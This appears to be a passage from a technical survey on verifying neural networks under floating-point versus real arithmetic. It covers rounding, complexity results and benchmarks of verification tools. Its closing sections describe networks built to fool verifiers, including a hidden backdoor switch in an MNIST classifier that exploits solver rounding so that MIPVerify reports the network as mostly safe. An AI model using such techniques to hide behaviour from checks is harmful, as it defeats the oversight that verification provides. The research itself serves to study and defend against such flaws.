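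The cause in the running example is rounding inside the computation, at a number so large that the gap between neighboring machine numbers is 2, while the inputs are 2⁻²³ apart. Working with finitely many numbers is not enough to cause it. *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure* (2024) shows that moving a function with Lipschitz constant L onto a finite grid of machine numbers raises the constant only to L + 1. When inputs and outputs share one evenly spaced grid, rounding two outputs changes their difference by at most one grid step, and two different inputs are at least one step apart, so rounding adds at most 1 to the constant.

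The float32 function satisfies a looser condition. For a and b between 0 and 2, each computed output is within 1 of the exact one, so the two computed outputs differ by at most |a − b| + 2. Murray's certification method uses a bound of this form, with the real-valued network's Lipschitz constant and a separate allowance for rounding.

Without such an allowance, even a known Lipschitz constant may not be enough to prove a bound on a network's floating-point output. Manino and colleagues trained 18 small networks of a design that guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1. If each of k inputs moves by at most 0.1, the output can rise by at most 0.1√k, and the benchmark labels a limit at exactly that height as safe. The guarantee is a theorem about real numbers, and this limit leaves no margin for rounding error. The label is probably right, since the output would come near the limit only if the network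 had its full permitted slope, but the theorem alone does not prove it for the C code.

Automatic differentiation, which machine learning libraries use to compute gradients, does not detect the jumps because it applies the rules of calculus to each operation. For the running example it returns a slope of 1 everywhere, although the computed function is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few points. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) proves that the mismatch between a function and its computed gradient can be much larger, because some floating-point networks produce arbitrarily chosen values together with arbitrarily chosen gradients. In exact arithmetic, the gradient that comes out of such a network would have to be proportional to the one that goes in.

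The same gap has had practical consequences in differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding noise to a published statistic. The noise is proportional to the statistic's sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change it. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, found that essentially every library calculated the sensitivity of a sum for idealized arithmetic and so added too little noise. They showed that realistic attacks could then extract information about individuals. They also recount an earlier example by Mironov, in which two lists of 64-bit numbers have exact sums that differ by 1 but computed sums that differ by 129. That example alone would not have broken a library, because the lists contain numbers as large as 2³⁰ and the usual formula would already have allowed for a much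 bigger change. Casacuberta and colleagues constructed cases in which the change exceeds what the formula allows.

### Very small regions

The float32 numbers nearest to 1 are 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) below it and 2⁻²³ (about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷) above it, so 1 is the only float32 number within 10⁻⁸ of 1. Every float32 network with one input is therefore robust in that region, whatever its weights, because the region contains no other input that the network could classify differently.

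Robustness can fail over the reals in the same region. For example, a network with one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(x − 1), can have the margin m = 2⁻²⁸ − h. The margin is 2⁻²⁸ at x = 1 and turns negative once x exceeds 1 + 2⁻²⁸, about 4 × 10⁻⁹ above 1. Claim R is false and claim F is true. No operation rounds at x = 1, so the two claims differ only in which inputs they cover.

This trivial robustness depends on carrying out the arithmetic the same way every time. The neuron in the running example returns 0 or 1 at x = 1, depending on the order of summation. If its output is a margin that must stay positive, claim E fails even on a region that contains only x = 1.

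With more inputs, a region is trivial only if it is narrower than the gap between floats around every component. Float32 numbers are dense near zero, with about 840 million positive ones below 10⁻⁸. A tiny region around an image therefore contains many representable neighbours if even one pixel is black, stored as 0.

The system around the network can make much larger regions trivial. If a camera delivers 8-bit pixels and the program divides them by 255, possible pixel values are about 0.0039 apart. A region that lets each pixel change by at most 0.003 then contains only the original image, so every network with a fixed recipe is robust on it. Proving the same robustness over the reals could take hours of computation, and the operator would learn no more about the images the camera can send than from running the network once.

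### Equivalence and symmetry

Engineers routinely rewrite a trained network to make it faster. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* describes one common rewrite, which concerns batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each neuron's output. Once training is over, the layer computes c·y + d, where the constants c and d come from the mean and variance of y and from two learned numbers. As *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) sets out, one can fold these constants into the layer before it:

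c·(Σ w_k x_k + b) + d = Σ (c·w_k) x_k + (c·b + d).

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with new weights c·w_k and a new bias c·b + d. Over the reals, the two sides are equal for every input.

Suppose a neuron has one input with weight 1 and bias 2²⁴, and the normalisation has c = 1 and d = −2²⁴. Before folding, the program computes the running example, (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴, and returns 0 for every x from 0.25 to 1. After folding, the bias is 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 0 and the program returns x. The property "y > 0 on [0.25, 1]" therefore fails before folding and holds afterwards. Folding removes a rounding error here, but a proof about either program does not by itself apply to the other.

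Folding can also change the real-valued network. The product c·w_k usually needs more than 24 significant bits, so the program rounds it before storing it as a float32 weight. Even in exact arithmetic, the folded network then computes a slightly different function from the original. The two functions agree exactly only if the folded weights and biases are exactly representable in float32.

Faster convolution algorithms raise the same problem without changing any weights. Manino and colleagues point to Winograd's method and Fourier transform methods, which reorganise the multiplications and additions and so accumulate different rounding errors.

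Floating-point arithmetic can also break symmetries. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes a sequence of items called tokens. Unless the designer adds information about position, shuffling the input tokens of a real-valued transformer shuffles its outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) prove in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* that this is not true in floating point. A transformer's attention layers add up contributions from all the tokens. If the additions run from left to right, as the paper assumes, rounding can depend on the order of the tokens, and suitable weights can make the outputs depend on it too. As long as all tokens are different, floating-point transformers can represent every function that treats the first two tokens as interchangeable, however it treats the order of the rest.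 The first two are an exception because a + b equals b + a in floating point too.

Their work also finds that floating-point transformers cannot represent some functions that do respect the symmetry when the sequence is long enough, because repeatedly adding the same number can stop changing the sum. In float32, a sum built by repeatedly adding 1 stops growing at 2²⁴. Real-valued transformers do not have this length limit.

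### Existence

Under the classical universal approximation theorem, neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem does not cover whether a verifier could prove anything about the resulting network. The margin of the toy network in the first section never goes below 0.5, but a verifier using crude intervals could not prove it positive. Perhaps different weights would compute the same function and give tight intervals.

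The interval universal approximation theorem confirms this for real arithmetic, up to an arbitrarily small error. Let f be a continuous function, and write ν♯(B) for the output interval that results from pushing a box of inputs B through a network ν. For every δ > 0 there is a network ν such that, for all boxes B in the region,

|min ν♯(B) − min f(B)| ≤ δ and |max ν♯(B) − max f(B)| ≤ δ.

The original proof covered ReLU networks. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends it to "squashable" activation functions, which can approximate a step function, and shows that constructing such a network is computationally hard in general. Over the reals, the error δ cannot be dropped from the result, because other work has proved that even some simple piecewise linear functions have no ReLU network that gives exact intervals.

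Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove a floating-point version in which the error is zero. For any function f, continuous or not, let f̂(x) be the floating-point number nearest to f(x). There is a floating-point network whose interval analysis returns exactly the smallest and largest values of f̂ on every box in [−1, 1]^d, where d is the number of inputs. Since a box can be a single point, the network also computes f̂ exactly.

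The theorem assumes rounding to nearest with ties to even, and sums computed from left to right with the bias added last. It covers formats with at least five exponent bits, including float16, float32 and float64. The activation function must take the value 0 somewhere and a moderate value elsewhere. It must also have a threshold that separates its smaller outputs from its larger ones, and must not change too steeply on either side. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh qualify if the software returns the correctly rounded value. The interval analysis also rounds to nearest rather than outwards, because it is meant to enclose the floating-point results, not the exact ones.

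The proof could not simply reuse the one for the reals, which relies on identities that rounding breaks. One of them builds the minimum of two numbers from ReLUs:

min(x, y) = ½·(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)).

In float32, with x = 1 and y = 2⁻²⁵, both x + y and x − y round to 1, so the right-hand side gives 0 instead of 2⁻²⁵. (Hwang and colleagues use y = 2⁻²⁴ and print 0 as the result. The formula actually gives 2⁻²⁵ there, which is still wrong.)

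The floating-point construction relies on there being only finitely many inputs. It first builds small networks that detect whether an input is above or below a given number, using rounding to map all inputs on one side to a single value. These networks are combined into detectors for boxes, and the box detectors into detectors for arbitrary sets of inputs. The last step takes, for each successive floating-point value, the set of inputs where f̂ is at least that value, and adds the detectors for these sets, weighted so that their sum at x is f̂(x).

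In floating point, the theorem holds even when the activation is the identity, σ(x) = x, although over the reals such a network can compute only affine functions. The running example partly shows why, since (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴ contains no ReLU but rounding makes it a staircase in float32. Hwang and colleagues also prove that programs made only of floating-point additions, multiplications and constants can reproduce any terminating program that takes finite floating-point inputs and returns finite or infinite outputs.

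Other activation functions lose expressive power in floating point, as *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows for cosine. Over the reals, cosine networks are universal approximators by the classical theorem, which covers non-polynomial activations. In float32, no cosine network can represent a function on [−2²⁶, 2²⁶] that takes different values at 0 and at 2⁻¹⁴⁹, the smallest positive float32 number. A weight large enough to separate these two inputs would overflow on the largest inputs. With a smaller weight, either adding the bias rounds away the difference, or both arguments stay so close to zero that their cosines round to 1. The two results are not fully comparable, because representing every float32 function requires distinguishing 0 from 2⁻¹⁴⁹, while approximating a continuous function does not.

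The same work removes two of the idealizations. It allows any summation order and, for several common activations, library functions that are not correctly rounded. Its result is about exact values, not intervals. For each summation order, some network computes the desired function, but the network may differ from one order to another. The result therefore does not provide a single set of weights that works under every order, which claim E requires.

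The result most relevant to verification concerns robust classifiers. Suppose an ideal classifier, not necessarily a neural network, assigns one class to all representable inputs within δ of each point in a set D. Hwang and colleagues prove that some floating-point network makes the same predictions on D and is "provably robust" there. This means that plain interval analysis of the region around each point gives output intervals in which the same class always wins. The toy network, for example, was robust but not provably robust in this sense.

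Hwang and colleagues' work is motivated by a gap in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, where they cite over 99% for ordinary networks and less than 63% for the best provably robust ones. Their theorem rules out one explanation, that floating-point networks with tight intervals cannot represent an accurate robust classifier. But it takes such a classifier as given and does not show how to learn one from data. The construction is also impractical, because for a function of a single float32 input that is positive everywhere on [−1, 1], the set detector as described needs one subnetwork for each interval of inputs, about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ in all. Trained networks are very different from this construction, and the theorem does not make their intervals any tighter.

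## How hard verification is under each meaning

The worst-case difficulty of proving a safety property depends on the arithmetic, and for some networks no program can do it.

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the effort grows with the length of the problem's description. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponentially long proofs, and EXPSPACE is like PSPACE but allows exponential memory. Each of these classes includes the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A problem is undecidable if no program answers all its instances correctly.

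Most of the results below concern whether a violating input exists. If that problem is in NP, a violation has a short proof. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, which is then in the class co-NP, and nobody knows a general way to write short proofs for it.

### ReLU networks over the real numbers

A violating input disproves claim R, but it may not be a short proof, because a real number can have infinitely many digits. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions on inputs and outputs. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange objected that a program cannot guess a real number unless something limits the number's length. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves the missing bound directly.

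A list of the active neurons, with one bit per ReLU, avoids the difficulty. The toy network from the first section has h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and margin 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. Here x ranges from −2 to 2 instead, so that the margin can reach zero. Listing h₁ as active and h₂ as inactive replaces h₁ with x and h₂ with 0, and adds the condition x ≥ 0. This leaves only the linear inequalities 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 1.5 − x ≤ 0. Linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time, and here it might return x = 1.5.

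The list proves only that a violation exists. On the original region from −1 to 1 the property holds, so every list gives a system with no solution, and a complete verifier has to rule out every list.

The problem is NP-hard because ReLU networks can encode 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true-or-false values satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". In the encoding, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", the neuron ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) outputs 1 when all three inputs are 0, which makes the clause false, and outputs 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s.

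The network also has to reject inputs such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues proposed a test for this, but Manino and colleagues found that it accepts every number from 0 to 1. They replaced it with x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, whose only solutions on that interval are 0 and 1. The theorem still holds, because Sälzer and Lange prove it with a different test. They also prove that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

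Verification can be hard even with one input, if that input has enough digits. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) studies narrow networks and packs all n truth values of a formula into one number, using the base-4 digit 1 for true and 3 for false. Each variable takes two bits, so a float32 number holds only 12 variables. The hardness proof therefore needs numbers with more digits as the formula grows.

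### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid, e^x/(e^x + 1), and tanh both contain the exponential function. A program can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether this remains true when the exponential function is also allowed. The question was still open in 2023, when Isac, Zohar and colleagues connected it to neural networks in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*.

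Their theorem covers networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Verifying these networks is decidable if and only if Tarski's extended arithmetic is.

One direction is a simple substitution. The equation y = sigmoid(x) says the same as (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, so anyone who could decide statements with exponentials could also verify the networks. For the other direction, Isac and colleagues build the logarithm out of activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

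sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

A verification query can express the inverses of sigmoid and tanh by requiring numbers a and b such that sigmoid(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. Logarithms then make it possible to express multiplication, because ln(uv) = ln u + ln v. The last step of the argument uses an older theorem about a restricted exponential function.

The second direction requires NLReLU. A positive answer to Tarski's question would give a verification algorithm for networks with only sigmoid or tanh, but such an algorithm might exist even if the answer is negative.

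The difficulty also depends on whether the answer must be exact. Suppose the question is whether an output can reach 0, and the verifier may answer "yes" if the output can reach −ε. With this tolerance, the problem is NP-complete for any Lipschitz-continuous activation, including sigmoid and tanh, according to an earlier result that Isac and colleagues cite.

Verification in float32 is decidable because a library routine for tanh returns a definite result for each of the 2³² bit patterns, and a program could in principle list all the results.

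### Finite formats

The same argument makes claim F decidable for every network with a fixed number of inputs, since a program can run the network on each representable input. Manino and colleagues did this for 16 networks with one input and up to 1,024 neurons. They ran the networks on every float32 number from −2 to 3, about 2.15 billion values. Claim E is also decidable if the set of permitted recipes is finite, although finding the worst summation order is itself a hard search problem.

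*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) classifies these problems for ReLU networks. If the network's weights are already stored in a finite format and the conditions are linear, finding a violation is NP-complete, just as it is over the reals.

Under floating-point semantics, the short proof is even simpler because it is just the violating input, which has a known number of bits and can be checked by running the network once. The problem is still NP-hard because the 3-SAT construction uses only the constants 0, ½ and 1, which any reasonable format represents exactly. Its sums never exceed the number of clauses, so float32 can represent them exactly for formulas with up to about 16 million clauses.

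### Bit-level conditions and very wide numbers

Before this classification, finite precision seemed to make verification harder. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying fixed-point networks is PSPACE-hard when the output condition is a bit-vector formula, which can apply bitwise "and", "or" and "not" to whole binary words. Checking whether such a formula alone has a solution is only NP-complete, so they attributed the extra difficulty to the network.

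Their proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for all a and c there is a b such that b differs from c exactly when a is true". Deciding whether these formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. The idea is to store a whole truth table in one number. The variables a and c have four combinations of values, so each variable becomes a 4-bit word:

a = 0011, c = 0101, b = ????

The network outputs the words for a and c as constants and takes the word for b as input. The output condition evaluates the formula with bitwise operations, which check all four cases at once, and requires the result to be 1111. The input b = 0110 gives this result, so the formula is true.

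If the formula were "for all a there is a b such that for all c ...", b could depend only on a. The part of the network that handles b would have to make its first two bits equal and its last two bits equal. No such word works, so the formula would be false.

With k "for all" variables, the words need 2ᵏ bits. For k = 30 that is more than a billion bits per number, but the problem description only has to state the width, which takes 31 binary digits. The proof relies on the description being much shorter than the numbers, so it does not apply to a fixed-width format such as float32.

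Alsmann and colleagues separate the ingredients:

| How the problem gives the arithmetic | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational numbers | NP-complete | – |
| Weights already stored in the finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, fixed-point width stated as a number | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, floating-point widths stated as numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

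They say that the richer specification language causes the jump to PSPACE and that readers have widely misunderstood the earlier result. Their table suggests, slightly differently, that the jump requires both bit-vector conditions and a width stated as a number. The NP results in the lower two rows also rest on the assumption that converting the weights to the new format takes polynomial time. That is a strong assumption if the format can be exponentially wide, because a weight like 1/3 uses every bit.

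The gap in the last row comes from exponents. An algorithm for fixed-point numbers can read all the numbers one bit at a time, starting from the lowest bit, and store only the carries. Floating-point addition first shifts one number to line it up with the other, and the shift can be so long that the algorithm would have to store exponentially many bits. If the exponent has a constant number of bits, the shift stays short and the problem is PSPACE-complete again.

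The second row applies to verifying a float32 network with a fixed recipe. In this case, claim F is no harder than claim R in terms of computational complexity.

### Inputs of any length

The difficulty of verification differs much more between the two arithmetics when the input can be arbitrarily long. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study transformers that accept or reject a sequence of symbols. They ask whether a given transformer accepts at least one sequence. Many verification tasks reduce to this question, for example by defining "accept" to mean that the transformer approves a badly formed message.

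Their first theorem states that the question is undecidable for a class of transformers in which each symbol's position enters the computation as a number that grows without limit, a small ReLU network may process the attention scores, and attention uses "hardmax". Hardmax divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which rules restrict which tiles may be neighbours and the goal is to build a valid triangle of any size that starts and ends with given tiles. For each puzzle, some transformer in the class accepts exactly the written-out solutions. A program that could tell whether such a transformer accepts anything could therefore tell whether each puzzle has a solution, which no program can do.

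The question stays undecidable even when the precision of each run is limited. A second theorem shows this for transformers with only about log n bits of precision on a sequence of length n. Each run then has finite precision, but the precision grows with n, so no single number format covers all runs.

The result changes when the format has a fixed width of b bits for every sequence. If attention uses hardmax or the more usual softmax, and the position signal repeats with period p and is added to the symbol's code, the question is in NEXPTIME, with b and p counted as part of the transformer's size. This is because a fixed-width transformer has a limited ability to distinguish sequences. If it accepts a very long sequence, one can cut pieces out without changing the output until the length is at most exponential in the transformer's size, so a program only has to search up to that length.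 For arbitrary position signals, with results too large for the format replaced by its largest value, the question is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard.

Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the undecidability extends from hardmax to softmax. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) cites a theorem from *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) showing that it does for two-layer softmax transformers, even without position signals. The 2026 paper leaves the one-layer case open.

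Graph neural networks show a similar pattern. Isac and colleagues mention that verification is undecidable for some of these networks, which take graphs of any size as input. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) proves that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete with finite-precision numbers.

Verification can remain extremely hard even with fixed precision. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, consider a different kind of transformer, in which each position copies from a single other position and may be restricted to earlier or later ones. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any sequence is EXPSPACE-complete. Some of these transformers have size polynomial in n but accept no sequence shorter than 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10, that bound has more than 300 digits.

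Bergsträßer and colleagues use exact rational numbers in their main proofs. They add that the results also hold for fixed precision, but for floating point only if operations are evaluated in one fixed, deterministic order. Their result is therefore about claim F, not claim E.

No real system reads inputs that long, and limiting their length can make the problem much easier. Sälzer and colleagues prove that it becomes NP-complete if the description of the problem is at least as long as the limit. If the description only states the limit as a binary number, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, for the same reason that stating a width as a number made fixed-point verification harder. *Checking Leakage Witnesses* shows that, with bounded length and finite arithmetic, certifying that a two-layer transformer never produces a forbidden output is co-NP-complete.

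All these theorems are about verifiers that always give the right answer. They do not exclude a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown".

### Why bit-level reasoning scales badly

Manino and colleagues suggest that real-valued verifiers may be solving a fundamentally easier problem than software verifiers. The classification above does not support this for linear conditions and a fixed format, since both problems are NP-complete. But NP-completeness is a poor guide to running times, because it ignores any polynomial difference in size, and here that difference is large.

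Henzinger and colleagues used a handwritten-digit recognition network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. Over the reals, its only nonlinear parts are 96 ReLUs, so a verifier that uses linear bounds has to split cases on the signs of at most 96 ReLU inputs.

Running the same layers in float32 takes 52,544 multiplications and about as many additions, each of which may round. Rounding makes each operation a step function with a huge number of steps, like (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴ in the running example. A bit-precise solver usually translates each operation into logical constraints on individual bits, including the shift that lines up the exponents and the final rounding. Representing the bits of all the intermediate results would alone take more than three million true-or-false variables. The solver also cannot simplify the sums by reordering or canceling terms.

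Fixed-point networks are easier in this respect because they round only once per neuron, or 106 times in this example. Henzinger and colleagues note, however, that fixed-point ReLU consists of an exponential number of flat pieces, which makes linear programming extremely inefficient.

Their remedy was to simplify the problem as much as possible before reasoning about bits. They first push intervals through the network, then delete ReLU cases that cannot occur and give each variable only as many bits as its interval requires. They also reuse multiplications, for example by computing 6x as 3x shifted left by one bit.

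The experiments used a 6-bit version of the network. At the smallest perturbation size, the best earlier encoding solved 92 of 99 robustness problems and the new one solved all 99. At four times that size, the earlier encoding solved 1 of 97 and the new one solved 54. Most of the gain came from the interval analysis, since the full method solved 318 problems across all sizes but only 107 without it.

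*An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) represents rounding with integer constraints instead of bits. For example, dividing s by four and rounding down gives the integer y that satisfies 4y ≤ s < 4y + 4. A general optimisation solver can then handle the network exactly, and in most cases it was about ten times faster than the bit-vector solvers. This works well when there is one rounding per neuron. Float32 would need such a constraint for almost every operation, with a step size that changes with the exponent.

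### Verifying network code in C

Software verifiers check ordinary programs and already model float32 arithmetic bit by bit, so in principle they can prove claim F for a network written in C. Manino and colleagues tested how well this works with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs. Each program lets the inputs take any float32 values that satisfy a pre-condition, runs some network code and calls an error function if the output violates the property. The verifier must decide whether the program can reach that call.

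The programs range from single activation functions to networks with about 170,000 parameters. The largest encode logic puzzles with up to 144 variables and 864 clauses, much like the construction in the NP-hardness proof. Manino and colleagues generate the puzzles with or without a solution, so they know the right answer in advance. Rounding doesn't change these answers, because an input that passes the 0-or-1 test in float32 lies within about 0.005 of 0 or 1, which is too close to make a false clause look true.

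Of the programs, 450 are safe and 462 are unsafe. The labels are less certain for the 331 programs from the neural network verification competition, where the original verdicts are about real-valued networks. Manino and colleagues reran the reported counterexamples on the C code and dropped 2 of the 208 unsafe problems because none of their counterexamples still worked. They had no such check for the 125 problems labelled safe, so a software verifier that correctly found a violation caused by rounding in one of these would be marked wrong.

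They ran eight verifiers, including CBMC and ESBMC, mostly in the versions from the 2024 software verification competition. Each run was limited to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest, so roughly one in five verdicts was wrong.

The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and the single-layer programs use layers of size 2 to 10. Real-valued verifiers handle far larger networks, but the results are not directly comparable because those verifiers specialise in neural networks and prove properties of the real-number function rather than the floating-point one.

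One possible explanation for the poor results was the C mathematics library, because the exact values of its functions differ between implementations and a verifier has to make assumptions about them. Manino and colleagues therefore gave the tools the source code of two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH, to analyse along with the network. The results improved only slightly, which may be partly because the added code is itself hard to analyse. CORE-MATH, for example, computes sines and cosines in 128-bit arithmetic, which most of the verifiers do not support.

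The tools have improved since researchers began testing them on network code. Most did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the release of the first NeuroCodeBench. The second version, released in late 2025, has had a more moderate effect so far. But when Manino and colleagues, who all work on ESBMC, ran its releases from 2018 onwards on the benchmark, some newer versions did worse than older ones.

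## When a proof over the real numbers carries over to float32

Real-valued verifiers handle much larger networks than bit-precise ones, so it would be convenient if their proofs also held for the float32 network. Claim R does not imply claim F in general. There is, however, an informal argument that it does in practice:

1. Rounding changes a network's scores only slightly.
2. A certified input has slack, meaning that its margin stays well above zero on the whole region.
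3. Therefore the float32 margin stays above zero too.

Few papers explain when a proof over the real numbers carries over to float32. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) defines what its verifier proves over the real numbers and remarks that computers introduce "usually small" rounding errors. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) notes that numerical precision has not been a key practical concern in machine learning, since trained networks tolerate small changes to their weights.

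Let s be the smallest real-valued margin on the input region, and let E be the largest difference between the float32 and real-valued margins at any representable input in the region. The float32 margin is at least s − E, so the proof carries over whenever s > E. But a verifier's "true" result guarantees only that s > 0, and a verifier that targets the reals doesn't compute E.

### How small the rounding is

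Apart from a tiny error due to subnormals, a dot product computed in floating point equals the exact dot product of the same inputs with slightly changed weights. The classical rounding-error bound limits the relative change in each weight to γ_n = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of inputs and u is the unit roundoff. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit in float32, this limit is about 784 × 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵.

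The first premise therefore depends on whether changing the weights by about 0.005% matters. Zombori and colleagues ran a similar test on a network trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They changed every weight by a random relative amount of up to 0.1%, about 20 times γ₇₈₄. Average accuracy went from 98.11% to 98.10%, and the share of test images for which a verifier could not rule out a nearby misclassification went from 4.38% to 4.37%.

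For a network like this one, rounding is probably harmless on nearly all inputs. The experiment does not show that it is harmless on all of them, because the noise was random, while rounding errors depend on the input and an attacker can search for an input where they add up to a harmful error. The tolerance also depends on that network's weights. If a neuron subtracts one term of size 10⁶ from another, a relative change of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ in either term changes the result by 47.

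### Certified inputs without slack

For any positive bound E on the float32 rounding error, a complete verifier will certify some inputs whose margin is smaller than E. Jia and Rinard prove that such inputs exist for every continuous network that is robust somewhere and does not put all inputs in the same class. Let f(x) be the smallest margin of class t within distance ε of x. This function is continuous, positive at an input where the network robustly predicts t, and negative at an input the network puts in another class. It therefore takes every value in between, so some input has 0 < f(x) < E. A complete verifier will certify that input because f(x) is positive.

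To find such inputs, they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses the commercial solver Gurobi. The search first darkens a test image to a brightness factor at which it still verifies as robust, but would not if the factor were about 10⁻⁷ lower. It then uses the verifier to find the input with the smallest margin in the region around the darkened image. That margin is just above zero. Finally, it makes random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that input, keeping the ones that lower the margin, until the float32 network's classification changes.

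They ran this on 32 images per dataset with each of the five convolution implementations, 320 cases in all, and found a counterexample in 82. The Winograd implementation, which is faster but accumulates more rounding error, accounted for 32 of these. In 18 cases the worst input was already misclassified before any random changes. Most of the failures happened because the verifier timed out before the search got close enough to the boundary, or because the verifier's boundary was too far from the implementation's.

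The search deliberately picked images with no slack, so a quarter of the cases doesn't estimate how often certificates fail in general. The experiment also doesn't isolate rounding in the network. Gurobi computes in float64 without tracking its own errors, so some of the claims may have been false over the reals as well.

An incomplete verifier might do better, because its loose bounds leave slack. This happened with CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, which proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard then built a network to defeat it. One class has a fixed score of 10⁻⁷. The other class's score comes from a ReLU whose bias makes its largest possible input on the region zero, so in exact arithmetic it never activates. CROWN proves this by merging the layers before the ReLU into one. The network computes those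 layers one after another with different rounding, and for some inputs the ReLU's output exceeds 10⁻⁷. Jia and Rinard found such inputs for all five implementations. To make the scores look ordinary, a final layer multiplies them by 10⁷ and clips them to between −2 and 2.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, for example proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it for 0.09999, does not guarantee robustness in float32. The larger radius leaves more room for rounding error only if the margin falls as the input moves outwards. A network whose margin is 10⁻⁷ everywhere is robust at every radius over the real numbers, but has the same room for rounding error at both 0.1 and 0.09999.

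### Wrong answers about the real-valued network

Zombori and colleagues attacked MIPVerify by exploiting rounding errors in its solver. Their network contains a neuron that computes ω·B − ω + 1, where ω is a huge weight such as 10¹⁷ and B is the output of an earlier neuron. When B = 1, the deployed network adds the bias last and gets (ω − ω) + 1 = 1, which is also the exact answer. Float64 numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so a solver that effectively computes (ω + 1) − ω gets 0. The researchers tested 8,500 combinations of ω and one other weight with three solvers, and MIPVerify failed to detect the neuron's true behaviour every time.

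They then used the neuron as a hidden switch in an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel exceeds 0.05, the network moves its prediction to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can always flip the switch, and the true share of attackable images is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, as if there were no switch. A weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious, but ordinary weights multiplied across layers can have the same effect. Their product reaches 2⁵⁴ with weights of about 6.5 over 20 layers, or about 2.1 over 50.

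Other tools also failed on the switch. RefinePoly, which combines a floating-point-sound analysis with a solver of the same type, wrongly declared 33 of 980 images safe. Zombori and colleagues suggest defending against the backdoor by randomly changing each weight by about one part in 10⁹ before verification, so that the two huge terms no longer cancel exactly. About half of all random draws permanently disable the backdoor. In one draw that left it working, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the test images.

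These certificates are false even over the reals, so they are not counterexamples to the argument from slack, which starts from a correct real-valued proof. The same is true of the attacks in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022). For a linear classifier w·x + b, the exact distance to the decision boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, but rounding can make the computed distance too large. They found misclassified inputs inside the computed radius for up to 23% of MNIST images with a linear classifier. Attacks could still succeed after they subtracted 0.1 from every radius, because the overestimate grows with the number of features and operations.

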